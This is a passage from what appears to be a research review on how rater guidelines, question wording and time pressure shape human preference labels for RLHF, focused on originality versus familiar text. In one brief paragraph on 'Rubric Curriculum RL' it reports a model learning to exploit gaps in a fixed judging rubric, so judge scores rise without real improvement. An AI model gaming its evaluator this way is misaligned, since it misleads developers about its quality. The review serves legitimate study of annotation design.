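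The middle tweets seemed milder after worse ones, which psychologists call a contrast effect. Similarly, after twenty stock jokes, the police report might seem more tired than it would at the start of a session. Or the stock jokes may set a standard for what a joke should be, making the gap year joke seem out of place. The tweet results favour contrast, but they concern hatefulness, and novelty may behave differently. Showing prompts and outputs in random order would at least prevent the sequence from favouring typical text throughout a dataset.

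What raters think about during the task may also affect their answers. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) compared 44 people in a control condition with 60 people in a condition designed to draw on their lived experience. The second group gave higher average harm ratings, 3.12 against 2.78. The difference appeared among people both with and without relevant lived experience, so a different mix of the two does not fully explain it. The second group's ratings of each item also varied more, but it gave about 20 ratings per item against the control group's 15 or so, and a larger sample tends to catch more of the variation. If the researchers did not assign people at random, other differences between the groups could also explain the results.

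### Naming the criteria before asking for a verdict

Guidelines usually list things to look for. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) provides data on whether reading and applying such a list changes the overall judgment. Crowdworkers judged 900 outputs, including news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers. One group checked each output for ten kinds of error, such as factual mistakes, irrelevance, repetition and refusal to answer, and then gave an overall score. A different group gave only an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

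Hosking and colleagues told two groups of annotators to imagine being the chatbot's user and consider how happy they would be with the response. Only one group checked the responses for errors before giving overall scores. For almost every kind of error, that group's overall scores correlated more closely with the errors than the other group's did. Hosking and colleagues call this priming, meaning that an earlier task influences a later judgment.

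A simple equation shows what might have changed:

overall score = c − w₁e₁ − w₂e₂ − … + everything else

Here c is a constant, each e is 1 if an output contains a particular error and 0 otherwise, and each w is the number of points a rater takes off for that error. When Hosking and colleagues fitted an equation of this kind to the scores from raters without a checklist, refusal had the largest weight. Factual errors and inconsistency with the request had much smaller weights, probably because they take more effort to notice. A rater who has just ticked "factually incorrect" on a checklist has that error in mind when giving an overall score and would find it awkward to give full marks, so the weight on factual errors should rise. This is the main reason to expect that naming a criterion in the guidelines will make it count for more.

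But the correlations could have risen for other reasons. In the checklist group, the same people marked the errors and gave the scores. Someone who disliked a response for its tone might give it a low score and also be quicker to see errors in it. That would produce a correlation even if the errors had no influence on the score. The other group's scores came from people who had not marked the errors, so ordinary disagreement between raters would weaken the correlation. A fairer test would have a third group mark the errors and compare those marks with both sets of scores.

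The two groups may also have had different information. Raters in the checklist group had instructions to check facts using Wikipedia or Google. If they found a false claim that the others missed, their scores could fall without any change in how much they cared about accuracy. Hosking and colleagues do not say that they assigned raters to the groups at random. The result is consistent with a change in how much weight raters gave to accuracy, but it does not rule out these other explanations.

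The average scores give a rough idea of the practical effect:

| Source of output | Score without checklist | Score after checklist | Outputs marked off-topic | Outputs marked inconsistent with request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 40B | 3.79 | 3.66 | 6.9% | 8.1% |
| MPT 30B | 3.76 | 3.77 | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| Human-written references | 3.62 | 3.50 | 6.1% | 4.7% |
| Command 52B | 3.59 | 3.51 | 4.4% | 4.4% |
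| Command 6B | 3.49 | 3.52 | 6.1% | 8.3% |

The top two models changed places, and the one that moved ahead, MPT, had fewer errors of both kinds, as one would expect if the checklist made errors count for more. Command 6B doesn't fit this pattern, since its score rose slightly despite its many errors. All the changes are small, so the ranking of models is weaker evidence than the correlations.

Naming a criterion did not ensure that raters could judge it. Hosking and colleagues told raters to assess each error separately and to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request. As a check, they sometimes showed an answer written for a different prompt. Raters correctly marked these answers as irrelevant but also found more factual errors in them, even though the mismatch did not affect whether their claims were true. The researchers suspect that raters quickly formed an overall opinion and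 let it affect the individual criteria.

Confident writing caused a similar problem. The researchers instructed models to answer either cautiously or assertively, then checked a sample of the outputs themselves. Crowdworkers marked 2.2% of the assertive answers as factually wrong, while the researchers marked 24.6%. For the cautious answers, the figures were 7.1% and 12.5%. Factual accuracy was on the crowdworkers' list in both cases, but they overlooked more errors when the tone was confident. If smooth and familiar phrasing has the same effect, telling raters to check the facts will only partly correct for it.

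Even a perfect error checklist would not remove all of the preference for typical text. Neither coffee joke is false, repetitive or off-topic, so giving those errors more weight would not change which joke annotators choose. Guidelines could affect that choice only if they included a criterion on which the jokes differ, such as originality.

### Explaining the rule or changing the question

Raters produce preference labels by choosing between two options, which the studies of tweets and errors did not test. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested such choices using short paths through a simple game rather than prose. A vehicle moves across a grid, losing a point for each move, gaining a point for each coin and earning 50 points for reaching the goal. The raters learned these rules and then compared pairs of paths.

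The researchers wanted to know whether they could get raters to compare paths by a particular rule. One rule uses partial return, the total points collected on the path shown. Another uses regret, the points lost by not making the best possible moves.

These rules can favour different paths. Suppose one path takes three moves away from the goal but collects two coins, for a total of −1, while the other takes three moves towards the goal and collects nothing, for a total of −3. Partial return favours the path with the coins. But that path ends six squares further from the goal, so if no more coins are available, its two-point lead becomes a four-point deficit by the end of the game, and regret favours the other path.

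Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues randomly assigned raters to an intervention or a control group. They tested three interventions: displaying each path's partial return or regret beside it, training raters to calculate and use one of these quantities, and changing only the question.

| Intervention | Intended rule | Raters (intervention/control) | Shift in labels towards the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed numbers | Partial return | 39/42 | Significant, p < 0.01 |
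| Displayed numbers | Regret | 43/42 | Significant, p < 0.01 |
| Training, same game | Partial return | 10/10 | Significant, p < 0.01 |
| Training, same game | Regret | 10/10 | Significant, p < 0.01 |
| Training, new game | Partial return | 10/10 | Significant, p < 0.01 |
| Training, new game | Regret | 10/10 | No significant shift |
| New question, predictable moves | Partial return | 9/9 | Small but significant, p < 0.05 |
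| New question, predictable moves | Regret | 9/9 | No significant shift |
| New question, random tunnels | Change in expected return | 10/10 | No significant shift |
| New question, random tunnels | Regret | 10/10 | No significant shift |

The displayed numbers affected choices even though the researchers never told raters to use them. This effect of changing the screen rather than the question suggests that raters may treat any number beside an output as a hint. A developer could not display a story's true quality, because nobody has that number, but an interface that shows a word count or a model's own score might influence raters without anyone intending it.

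Training also worked well in the game raters had trained on. They learned to calculate the quantity, saw a worked example and practised with feedback. According to the procedure description, the question also changed to match the training, so the new wording may explain part of the effect.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether training carries over by teaching raters in the delivery game and then having them judge paths in a different game, in which a spaceship tries to reach Earth. Raters trained on partial return still followed it more than the control group did, but training on regret had no such effect. The researchers suspect that calculating regret and then learning another game was too tiring, and raters in that group did report more trouble focusing. The control group's choices were also fairly close to the regret rule already, which left less room for improvement. The result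 suggests teaching an easily applied rule to raters who will train on one kind of writing and judge another.

Changing the question is closest to what a guideline writer might try, since it takes almost no effort. The control group read "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices slightly towards partial return. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" did not significantly move them towards regret.

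The researchers then added tunnels that sent the vehicle to random places. This separated regret from a third rule, the change in expected return, which counts the points on the path plus any improvement in the player's prospects. For that rule they asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The question significantly increased agreement with regret (p < 0.05), but not with the intended rule. The question about better decision-making, which they had written for regret, again had no significant effect. The researchers could not reliably predict how their questions would affect the labels, and anyone writing guidelines about originality or cliché will probably have the same difficulty.

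These groups had only nine or ten people each. The significance tests compared individual labels, and each person supplied about 50 of them, so one or two unusual raters could account for much of a small difference. The null results are just as uncertain, because tests on groups this small could easily miss a modest effect.

It also isn't clear whether raters' judgments of prose would be easier or harder to influence than their judgments in the game. The game had known rules and an exact best move, so a trained rater could work out the answer. A rater comparing stories has to rely on taste, which may be more sensitive to how the question is asked, if survey research is a guide. It is a separate question whether a choice influenced in this way still counts as the rater's preference.

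Closer agreement with a rule did not always give a better model. Raters trained on partial return followed it more closely, but the reward functions learned from their labels performed comparatively poorly. The researchers attribute this to a technical limit on how much can be inferred about the underlying rewards from such labels. Studies of protocols that lower α should therefore also check the effect on the trained model.

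### The same layout can affect people and models differently

Although testing many layouts on human raters is expensive, *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason not to rely on language models for early tests. The researchers had seven models label the same 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech under 12 task designs, three times each, and compared the results with Kern and colleagues' human labels. They kept the definitions and basic instructions the same, so the experiment tested the structure of the task rather than its wording.

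Asking for both labels together lowered the share of tweets that people labeled offensive by about 6.0 percentage points and raised the share that models labeled offensive by about 2.7 points.

These two figures are only roughly comparable. The human raters saw both categories as boxes on one screen, with hate speech first, while the models answered both questions in one request. The rise was 2.7 points when the models answered about offensive language first, but only 1.1 points when they answered about hate speech first, which is closer to the human layout.

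The 2.7-point effect of asking the questions jointly also varied across models, with a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, so some models probably showed little or no rise. When Reiter and colleagues accounted for this variation, the average effect was no longer statistically significant. The results do not establish that joint questions make language models in general more likely to call a tweet offensive, but the models clearly did not reproduce the human result.

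Presenting tweets in groups of six had a larger average effect on the models, lowering the share labelled offensive by 5.9 points. Asking the models to state their confidence raised that share by 2.3 points, although the question was only meant to measure how sure they were. Across designs that did not ask for confidence, the models' labels varied more than the human labels did across the five original versions, though the two sets of designs differed.

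Repeating a single design would not have revealed these effects. When the same model repeated the same task, its labels agreed closely, with a median kappa of 0.91. (Kappa, like Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance.) When the design changed, the median fell to 0.76. Getting the same labels twice from the same screen shows that the procedure is repeatable. To learn how much the labels depend on the screen, a developer would have to change it and test it on human raters.

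## Guidelines that ask raters to value originality

Asking raters to value originality would favour the gap year joke, which is further from what people expect of a coffee joke. The instruction needs careful wording, though, because a string of random words is also unexpected.

### The reasons raters usually give

In HelpSteer3, a later dataset in the HelpSteer series, raters explained their choices in writing. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, used GPT-5 to turn these explanations into short lists of specific points. In one case, a user wanted advertisements for a product called Tips, telling people to play in advance to relieve stress. The raters objected that one answer left out the product's name, used hashtags and exceeded the length limit, and that the other didn't mention playing in advance. Both answers use stock advertising questions, "Feeling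 stressed?" and "Stress got you down?", but none of the listed points is about these questions.

This may be partly because of how Wang and colleagues made the lists. They told GPT-5 to keep only concrete problems and drop vague or subjective remarks, so it might have dropped any complaint that a slogan felt stale. Guidelines that demand evidence for every reason could discourage raters from making such complaints at all, because it is much harder to prove that a phrase is tired than to point out a missing product name.

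Wang and colleagues also had three raters judge each of 350 creative-writing samples, and kept only the 207 without disagreement. In one of their examples, the raters mentioned confusing characters, a mismatch with the prompt and an undeveloped setting. Two examples can't establish what raters value in general, but they show how easily raters can leave out originality, even when the task is creative.

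Removing pairs that raters disagree on would be a mistake in training data meant to reduce α, though it makes sense for a test set, which needs clear answers. Raters will often disagree about two equally good jokes, and a preference for typical text matters most in those pairs.

### Four kinds of instruction

Guideline writers can name originality as a criterion, define it, forbid raters to reward familiarity, warn them against rewarding mere strangeness, or do all of these at once.

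| Instruction | Example for jokes | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Name originality | Consider how original each joke is. | Raters give originality some weight |
| Define originality | An original joke makes a connection that most jokes on the subject don't make. | Raters mean the same thing by the word |
| Forbid rewarding familiarity | Don't prefer a joke because you recognise its form. | Raters discount a feeling of ease or recognition |
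| Warn against strangeness | Don't prefer a joke just because it is odd. | Raters still require the joke to work |

The reward equation helps to show why naming originality is not enough. Let o be the originality that raters see in an output and w the weight they give it. If q now covers every other aspect of quality, the reward becomes

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + w o(x, y) + α log base(y | x) + noise

Naming originality should raise w, while an instruction to ignore familiarity aims at α itself. But suppose the guidelines don't define originality and raters take it to mean rarity. In the extreme case, o is simply −log base(y | x), and the two terms combine into (α − w) log base(y | x). After training, the exponent on the base model's probability is

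γ = 1 + (α − w)/β

In the first coffee example, the whole-text values of α and β are 0.5 and 0.1, and the police report joke is twice as probable as the gap year joke. If w, the weight on originality, is zero, γ is 6 and the tuned model favours the police report joke by 64 to one. If w is 0.5, the two effects cancel, γ is 1 and the odds return to two to one. If w is 0.7, γ is −1 and the model favours the gap year joke by two to one. It would also favour improbable outputs in general, and only their lower quality would limit this preference.

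The formula is idealised, but it suggests that rarity is a poor definition of originality, because the correction works only if w happens to be close to α. With a better definition, raters would reward an unusual joke only if it was also funny.

### Telling raters to ignore what is typical

In *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026) explicitly told raters not to reward familiarity, though the raters judged images, not text. They suspected that automatic metrics, which score how well an image matches its prompt, favour prototypical images. A prototypical image shows a familiar or central member of a category, such as a robin rather than a penguin for "bird".

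Each test item had a prompt and two images. One prompt called for an animal by a pond, with a single small branch behind it. The correct image showed a cockroach with the branch as described. The other showed a cat, a more typical animal, but got the branch wrong.

Six raters judged 900 such pairs. Their guidelines required them to check only whether an image matched the prompt, including any counts, colours and positions. They were not to prefer an image for being common, realistic, attractive or prototypical, unless the prompt required it. A majority chose the correct image in 91% of the animal pairs, 86% of the pairs showing people and 82% of the object pairs. The average kappa between two raters was 0.68.

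The metrics did much worse. CLIPScore, a widely used one, scored the correct image higher in only 25% to 32% of pairs. GPT-5 reached 51% to 56%, even though its prompt also included an instruction to judge only whether the image was correct. The comparison with the raters is a little unfair to GPT-5, because they saw both images together, while GPT-5 scored each image separately on a four-point scale and a tie counted as a failure.

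All the raters received the instruction, so the study can't show whether they would have done as well without it. They could also check their answers by counting branches, and a rater judging coffee jokes has nothing equivalent to count. The less typical image was always the correct one, so a rater who just liked unusual images would have scored well too. To test the instruction, researchers would have to give it to a random half of the raters and include pairs in which the typical image is correct.

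Still, the exception for what the prompt requires is worth copying. If a user asks for a classic knock-knock joke, the familiar form is part of what they want, and a rater who marks the joke down for being familiar is misreading the request.

### Defining originality with a list of clichés

In *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote a fuller set of instructions for Ekphrasis, a benchmark in which language models receive a brief for an image and describe what it should show. For a brief about time pressure, a model might propose the cliché of an hourglass, with storm clouds and a figure running out of sand. Luo and colleagues contrast this with another image that fits the brief, a subway map whose lines branch into deadlines and whose stations collapse into missed opportunities.

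Raters compared plans in pairs, on one criterion at a time: usefulness, expressiveness or novelty (the benchmark's word for originality). For novelty, the guidelines told them to prefer the idea that better avoided or transformed the images models commonly use for that brief, as long as it remained meaningful. The guidelines also told them not to reward randomness, obscurity or "off-brief weirdness". This wording includes all four kinds of instruction.

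Raters also saw a list of clichés for each brief. This solves a real problem, because a rater who has read two plans for a picture about calmness can't know that a dozen other models also thought of plants. Luo and colleagues built the lists automatically. When comparing plans by two models, they took the answers of the other twelve models in the study, three from each, which gave 36 ideas. A language model broke every idea into parts, such as its main image and the mechanism that conveys the meaning, and software grouped similar parts together. Each group then received a score:

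cliché score = 0.45 × coverage + 0.35 × centrality + 0.20 × convergence

Coverage is the share of models that used the idea. Centrality measures how strongly the idea is connected to the other ideas for that brief, and convergence measures how close its versions are in meaning. The highest-scoring groups became questions for the rater. For calmness, the question might be which plan avoids common plant imagery or makes it more specific.

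Neither of the two models being compared was used to make the list. Otherwise, a model that gave much the same answer three times could have helped get its own idea counted as a cliché.

This definition compares a text with other models' answers rather than with a base model's probabilities. That may be the better comparison for a developer worried about mode collapse, where the complaint is that all the answers sound alike. But chat models may share a habit that is rare in the base model's training text, and raters who penalise it would not necessarily lower α. A developer who uses such lists would therefore still need to measure α separately.

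### Do the lists change judgments?

Luo and colleagues tested the lists on a model judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The judge's novelty verdicts matched the raters' majority in 180 of 235 comparisons (76.6%) with the specific list for each brief, and in 131 (55.7%) with general questions about novelty. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 14 to 28 percentage points.

Luo and colleagues take this large gain as evidence that the lists improve judgments of novelty, but the raters had worked from cliché lists too. If a judge and a rater are both told that plants are the cliché for calmness, they will agree more often, whether or not people would independently find plants stale. The result is better evidence that a specific list changes verdicts than that it makes them more accurate. A cleaner test would compare both versions of the judge with raters who had never seen a list.

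Fewer than a third of the list items were acceptable as written. Three people checked each of 300 items for problems such as naming a cliché that only one answer had used, or revealing the content of one of the plans being compared. A majority accepted 86 items, wanted to revise 153 and rejected 58, with no majority on the other three. A developer who generates such lists automatically therefore needs someone to edit them.

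Asking about novelty separately revealed differences between models that a single question would have hidden. According to the model judge, GPT-5.4 wrote the most useful plans. Kimi K2.6 wrote the most novel ones but was only slightly above average for usefulness, while Grok 4.3 was well above average for usefulness and slightly below average for novelty. A rater who is asked only which plan is better has to weigh usefulness against novelty, and the label does not record how they did it.

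### What professional writers count as creative

The warning against strangeness matters because most unusual wording isn't good. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 26 professional writers to read short passages of fiction closely. Half of the 100 main passages came from *New Yorker* stories. Two open models, OLMo and OLMo-2, wrote the other half from one-sentence summaries of the human passages. A smaller follow-up added passages by GPT-5 and Claude 4.1.

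Saakyan and colleagues define a creative expression as one that meets three conditions:

- It makes sense on its own.
- It makes sense in context and flows naturally, which they call being pragmatic.
- It is novel, meaning unusual, surprising or original in that context.

The interface highlighted expressions in each passage, and the writers answered a yes-or-no question about each condition. The guidelines also required a novel expression to be surprising in some way and "not simply 'strong'". They included examples of sense and nonsense, and an example of novel personification in which tables seem to have grown heavier since a woman walked in. Writers also had to explain every expression they marked as novel.

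The researchers compared these judgments with n-gram novelty, which measures how rare an expression's word sequences are in a very large collection of text. This measure is related to surprisal but uses phrase counts instead of a language model's predictions. Each standard deviation increase in n-gram novelty roughly doubled the odds that a writer would judge the expression creative. But even among the quarter of expressions with the rarest wording, about 91% of judgments were negative.

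About a quarter of the creative expressions had below-average n-gram novelty, so common wording could be creative too. One was the plainly worded "Even when you're here, you're not here", which a writer praised for conveying the narrator's emotional disconnection. By contrast, GPT-5 wrote of morning blessings said "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", a very rare wording that did not work in its context.

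Models seem especially prone to this kind of failure. In the human passages, rarer wording had no detectable effect on whether an expression fitted its context. In OLMo-2's passages, each standard deviation increase in rarity lowered the odds of fitting by almost 40%, and in OLMo's by about 16%. The results for GPT-5 and Claude, which had each written only five passages, were in the same direction but not statistically significant.

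This is a problem for guidelines that only mention originality, because raters who reward rare wording in model outputs will sometimes reward sentences that don't fit. The professional writers mostly avoided this: only 3% of their "novel" marks went to expressions that made no sense on their own, and 5% to expressions that made no sense in context. It may have helped that they answered questions about sense alongside the question about novelty, went through training, and earned about $100 for two or three hours' work. Crowdworkers given a vaguer question could easily do worse.

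### Do readers prefer novel writing?

Saakyan and colleagues then tested whether these qualities predict which of two passages people prefer. They had no writers' judgments for the new passages, so they used GPT-5 to find the novel expressions and the ones that did not fit, and divided each count by the passage's length.

The expert preferences came from writers who compared pairs of imitations of famous authors, one by a trained writer and the other by a model. The crowd preferences came from LMArena, a website where people compare the outputs of two models. Each dataset had 450 comparisons. In the table, a number above 1 means that having more such expressions raised a passage's odds of winning, and a number below 1 means it lowered them.

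| Readers | Odds ratio for novel expressions | Odds ratio for expressions that don't fit |
|---|---|---|
| Expert writers | 1.88 (p = 0.014) | 0.95 (p = 0.83) |
| Crowd | 1.24 (p = 0.054) | 0.77 (p = 0.020) |

Both groups leaned towards the more novel passage, which is compatible with the claim that raters favour typical text. GPT-5 counted expressions that were unusual in a good way, such as a powerful metaphor or an interesting detail about a character, so its count reflects quality as well as novelty. α measures how strongly raters favour typical text when quality is fixed. A rater can enjoy a fresh metaphor and still pick the more familiar of two equally good ones.

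The table isn't enough to conclude that experts forgive awkward writing while the crowd doesn't, because the two groups read different texts and GPT-5 was bad at finding expressions that don't fit. On a scale from 0 to 100 that penalizes both wrong finds and misses, it scored about 41 for novel expressions but only 13.5 for ill-fitting ones.

### Disagreement and box-ticking

Raters may agree less about originality than about errors, because what seems unusual depends on what a person has read. The gap year joke follows the pattern "X is just Y that did Z", which someone who spends a lot of time online may have seen hundreds of times.

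Saakyan and colleagues report a kappa of 0.78 for novelty, but this is weak evidence that the writers found the same expressions novel. For a yes-or-no question, the version of kappa they used equals 2P − 1, where P is the share of cases on which two raters agree. The writers marked only about 7% of expressions as novel. Two writers who each marked 7% at random would agree on about 87% of expressions, nearly always because both had left them unmarked, and would get a kappa of 0.74.

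The writers also seem to have disagreed a lot about the rarest wording. Only 9% of their individual judgments were "creative", but 21% of the expressions were rated creative by at least one writer. If the writers had always agreed, the two figures would be the same.

For Ekphrasis, Luo and colleagues report a kappa of 0.60, with all three raters giving the same answer in 62.5% of comparisons. These figures pool all three criteria, so they don't show whether novelty was harder to agree on than usefulness.

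Some of this disagreement reflects real differences in judgment, which guidelines shouldn't try to remove. They can remove the disagreement that comes from raters defining originality differently. A list of clichés helps by giving every rater the same background, and worked examples help too. Luo and colleagues chose examples that cover difficult cases: a useful but clichéd plan, a vivid one that misses the task, and an unusual one that is too vague to picture.

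Asking for written reasons can also make raters more careful, but Saakyan and colleagues asked for them only when a writer marked an expression as novel. Marking nothing was therefore quicker, which may have lowered the number of marks. In a preference task, the developer can avoid this by asking for a few words about both outputs.

Raters may apply a list mechanically, even though a plan can avoid every listed cliché and still be dull. Luo and colleagues therefore told raters to treat the list as a cue and forbade them to pick the winner by counting the items each plan satisfied. They also allowed ties only when there was no clear and explainable winner, so that raters could not use a tie to avoid a difficult judgment.

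Training can make the problem worse, because a model will learn to exploit gaps in a fixed list of criteria. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to write fiction, using a model judge with such a list. The judge's scores rose steadily, but the stories' win rate against the original model's stories did not consistently improve. Adding a new criterion every 100 training steps, and giving the newest criterion half of the total weight, worked better. Human readers preferred the resulting stories to those of the original model 70.5% of the time.

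Their method also had the judge compare stories instead of scoring them one by one, so the changing criteria may not explain all of the improvement. But the same thing could plausibly happen with clichés. If raters penalise the mugging pun for long enough, the tuned model will stop using it and may start to overuse another cliché. The list should come from recent outputs, and someone has to keep it up to date.

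### A usable guideline for the coffee jokes

A vague guideline might read: "Choose the funnier, more creative joke." It names originality, more or less, but doesn't define it or say what to do when the more creative joke is less funny. A more usable version would be:

> 1. Write down the idea behind each joke in a few words. If you can't find one after a second reading, the joke doesn't work.
> 2. If one joke is clearly funnier, choose it.
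> 3. If they are about equally funny, choose the more original one. An original joke makes a connection that isn't on the list of common coffee jokes, or gives a listed one a new twist.
> 4. Don't choose a joke because you recognise its form, unless the user asked for a classic. Don't choose one just because it is strange.
> 5. If neither joke is funnier or more original, record a tie.

The list might include puns on "mug", "grounds" and "latte". The developer could compile it by asking a dozen other models for coffee jokes and having an editor pick out the ideas that recur.

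A rater following these steps might write "mugged pun" for the police report joke and "coffee as an aimless young traveller" for the gap year joke. If both seem about equally funny, the rater picks the gap year joke, because its idea isn't on the list.

Two invented jokes could serve as worked examples. "Coffee is a Tuesday that forgot its trousers" is unusual but has no idea behind it, so it fails at the first step. "The coffee reported a mugging, but the police said there were no grounds" combines two listed puns. Some raters will call that a new turn and others won't, so the developer should specify in the guidelines which answer it wants.

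Using originality only to break ties keeps raters from choosing a worse joke for the sake of novelty. But if familiarity makes the police report seem funnier, the rater will choose it in the second step without considering originality. Writing down both ideas first should help a little, since it makes the rater work out the gap year joke before comparing the two. A developer who wants more protection could ask separately which joke is funnier and which is more original, as Luo and colleagues did with usefulness and novelty. This requires an extra judgment per pair, but it lets the developer set w deliberately instead of leaving it to each rater.

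## Time per judgment

A rater who writes down the idea behind each joke before choosing will take longer than one who just picks a favourite. It isn't clear how the extra time will affect the choice. It could help the rater understand the gap year joke, but it also gives them time to find fault with an unusual joke, and the police report joke is so familiar that there is little in it to object to.

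Experiments support both predictions. Most of them used pictures or ideas rather than text and changed how people thought rather than how much time they had, and none measured α.

### A quick reaction and a second look

*A Dual-Process Perspective on Fluency-Based Aesthetics* (Graf and Landwehr, 2015) gives the fullest statement of the prediction that time helps unusual text. Its theory divides liking into two stages. The first is automatic and takes almost no effort. People compare how easily they take something in with how easy they expected it to be, and they feel pleasure if it is easier than expected and displeasure if it is harder. Anyone who stops there bases their judgment on that feeling.

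How much people like familiar things depends partly on what they expect. Graf and Landwehr describe an experiment by Dechêne and colleagues (2009) in which people saw 40 Japanese characters too briefly to notice them. One group then rated 20 of these mixed with 20 new ones, and another group rated only the 40 old ones. The usual liking for familiar characters appeared only when they were mixed with new ones. A rater who sees only smooth chatbot prose all day may likewise come to expect it and get little pleasure from it.

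The second stage is deliberate, and people reach it only if they are able and motivated to think further. Displeasure can motivate them, because it signals that the thing needs more effort, and so can a general wish to understand. Pleasure makes further thought less likely, since someone who has understood a joke at once sees no reason to keep thinking about it.

Three things can happen in the second stage. If the text gets easier with effort, the reader finds it interesting, as with the gap year joke once they recognise the aimless young traveller. If it stays hard, they find it confusing, as they probably will with "Coffee is a Tuesday that forgot its trousers". If it was easy all along, they find it boring, because they were willing to make an effort but had nothing to work out. The police report joke should lose the most appeal this way.

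On this theory, more time should lower α, but only if raters use it to think and like the unusual text more as a result. A tight limit can prevent that thinking, but raters without a limit still need the motivation to do it, and they may have little by the fortieth pair of the day.

### Pictures, chairs and lamps

Graf and Landwehr tested the theory in *Aesthetic Pleasure versus Aesthetic Interest* (2017). In their first experiment, 424 people rated nine abstract pictures, which a separate group had found easy, moderately hard or hard to take in. Some participants rated the pictures on gut reaction. Others had to write their own title for each picture before rating it.

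Both groups found the easier pictures more pleasing, but the gap was smaller among those who wrote titles. Writing a title also raised ratings of pleasure and interest overall. During the experiment, ratings of how easy the pictures were increased more among the title writers, and a rise in ease was associated with greater interest, as the theory predicts.

However, if the effort of overcoming difficulty makes pictures more interesting, titles should have raised interest most for the hard pictures, and there was no significant sign of this. The cause is also unclear because people rated interest before they rated ease for the second time, so finding a picture interesting may have made it seem easier.

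The second experiment showed 502 people product designs in settings that either suited the product or didn't, such as a chair beside a wardrobe or in a park. The researchers expected the odd setting to make people think harder about the product. Typical chairs and lamps scored higher on pleasure, while atypical ones scored higher on interest. For these products, the odd setting weakened the link between typicality and pleasure. People preferred atypical bikes on every measure in both settings, and the researchers left bikes out of the main analysis after seeing this.

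Participants also rated each design's overall attractiveness, the experiment's closest measure to a preference label. These ratings followed pleasure more closely than interest. A rater could therefore spend a minute on the gap year joke, come to find it more interesting, and still choose the police report.

*When Challenging Art Gets Liked* (2015) gives the theory some further support. Among viewers with little experience of art, thinking a portrait through seemed to increase liking only for challenging portraits. This is encouraging for a developer who hires crowdworkers without literary training, though looking at a portrait is very different from comparing two chatbot answers.

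### Careful choices and safe ideas

Experiments on choosing ideas suggest the opposite. Wronska (2020), in *People suck at recognizing creative ideas. Here's a way to overcome this*, describes two by Zhu and colleagues (2017). Participants read 18 ideas for encouraging people to take the train and picked the six they thought were most creative. Experts had already scored the ideas. Participants were told that a creative idea had to be original and useful. Half chose by intuition and half by careful analysis.

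The intuitive group was faster than the analytical group, and its choices were more creative, more original and no less useful. Its choices also scored above the average of the 18 ideas on creativity and originality, while the analytical group did no better than chance on either. The result held in the second experiment, which reversed the order in which people selected and rated the ideas.

Wronska suggests that original ideas come with practical problems, and that analysis draws attention to them. For example, someone who analyzes an unusual scheme for filling trains will soon wonder who would pay for it. But she notes that the experiments had no control group. Intuition may have helped people choose, or analysis may have hurt them, and an ordinary rater, given neither instruction, could fall anywhere between the two groups.

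Zhu and colleagues did not set the time per judgment either. The intuitive group was faster because of its instructions, which may also have changed what people looked for. *Errors in Idea Evaluation* (Blair and Mumford, 2007) proposes that the standards people apply are a key influence on how they judge new ideas. If analysis makes people apply a stricter standard of feasibility, a time limit alone might not reproduce the effect.

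An earlier experiment by Ritter, van Baaren and Dijksterhuis (2012), in *Creativity*, separated careful thought from delay. People listed ideas immediately, after thinking about the problem, or after a period of distraction, then picked the most creative idea from their own list. The distracted group came up with ideas about as well as the group that had thought about the problem, but was better at picking the best one. However, the delay came before people wrote anything down, and they judged their own work, so a developer can't use the result to decide whether raters should spend ten seconds or sixty on someone else's jokes.

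The results for pictures and ideas may differ because the experiments gave people different things to think about. Titling a picture meant looking for a meaning that ties it together, while analysing a transport scheme meant asking whether it would work. More time could therefore lower α if raters spend it trying to understand an unusual text, and raise α if they spend it looking for defects. Asking raters to write down the idea behind each joke is closer to the title task, while asking them to justify their choice with a specific fault is closer to the analysis of ideas.

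### Raters at their own pace

The most direct evidence on how raters spend their time comes from *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers from a public dataset and had three people judge each pair, using 300 raters who judged ten pairs each. The screen blurred all the text, and raters uncovered it by moving the mouse over it. The researchers could therefore record which words each person read, for how long and in what order.

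Raters re-read something, either the prompt or an answer, in 54% of trials. They re-read the answer they went on to choose in 38% of trials and the one they rejected in 25%. Of those who re-read anything, 74% finished on the answer they chose. De Langis and colleagues interpret this as a final check before submitting. If they are right, raters spent some of the extra time confirming a choice they had more or less already made.

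The raters often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.25, which means that two raters picked the same answer in roughly 62% of pairs, when guessing would give 50%. The researchers compared raters who agreed with each other and raters who didn't:

| Average | Raters who agreed | Raters who disagreed | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading time per word | 315 ms | 338 ms | 0.006 |
| Moves between prompt and answers | 2.42 | 2.56 | 0.001 |
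| Share of words read | 58% | 57% | 0.68 |

Re-reading was more common among raters who agreed (p = 0.001), while going back and forth between the two answers was more common among those who disagreed (p = 0.002). These findings are compatible if a single return is usually a check and repeated returns are a sign of indecision.

The time difference is only about 7%, or roughly six seconds for two answers of average length. It is also less certain than the p-value suggests, because the test treats all the comparisons as independent even though, with three raters per pair, each rater's reading record is used in two of them.

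### Why hard pairs are slow

Raters who choose their own pace slow down on hard pairs, which are also the pairs they disagree about. Slow judgments would therefore go with disagreement even if the extra time did no harm, so the table doesn't show that raters should hurry.

A model that psychologists often use for quick decisions, the drift-diffusion model, makes this precise. Picture a running tally of evidence that starts at zero. It drifts towards the better-liked option at a rate v, with random wobbles on the way, and the rater chooses when it reaches b on one side or −b on the other. The threshold b is the amount of evidence the rater wants before deciding. With the size of the wobbles scaled to 1,

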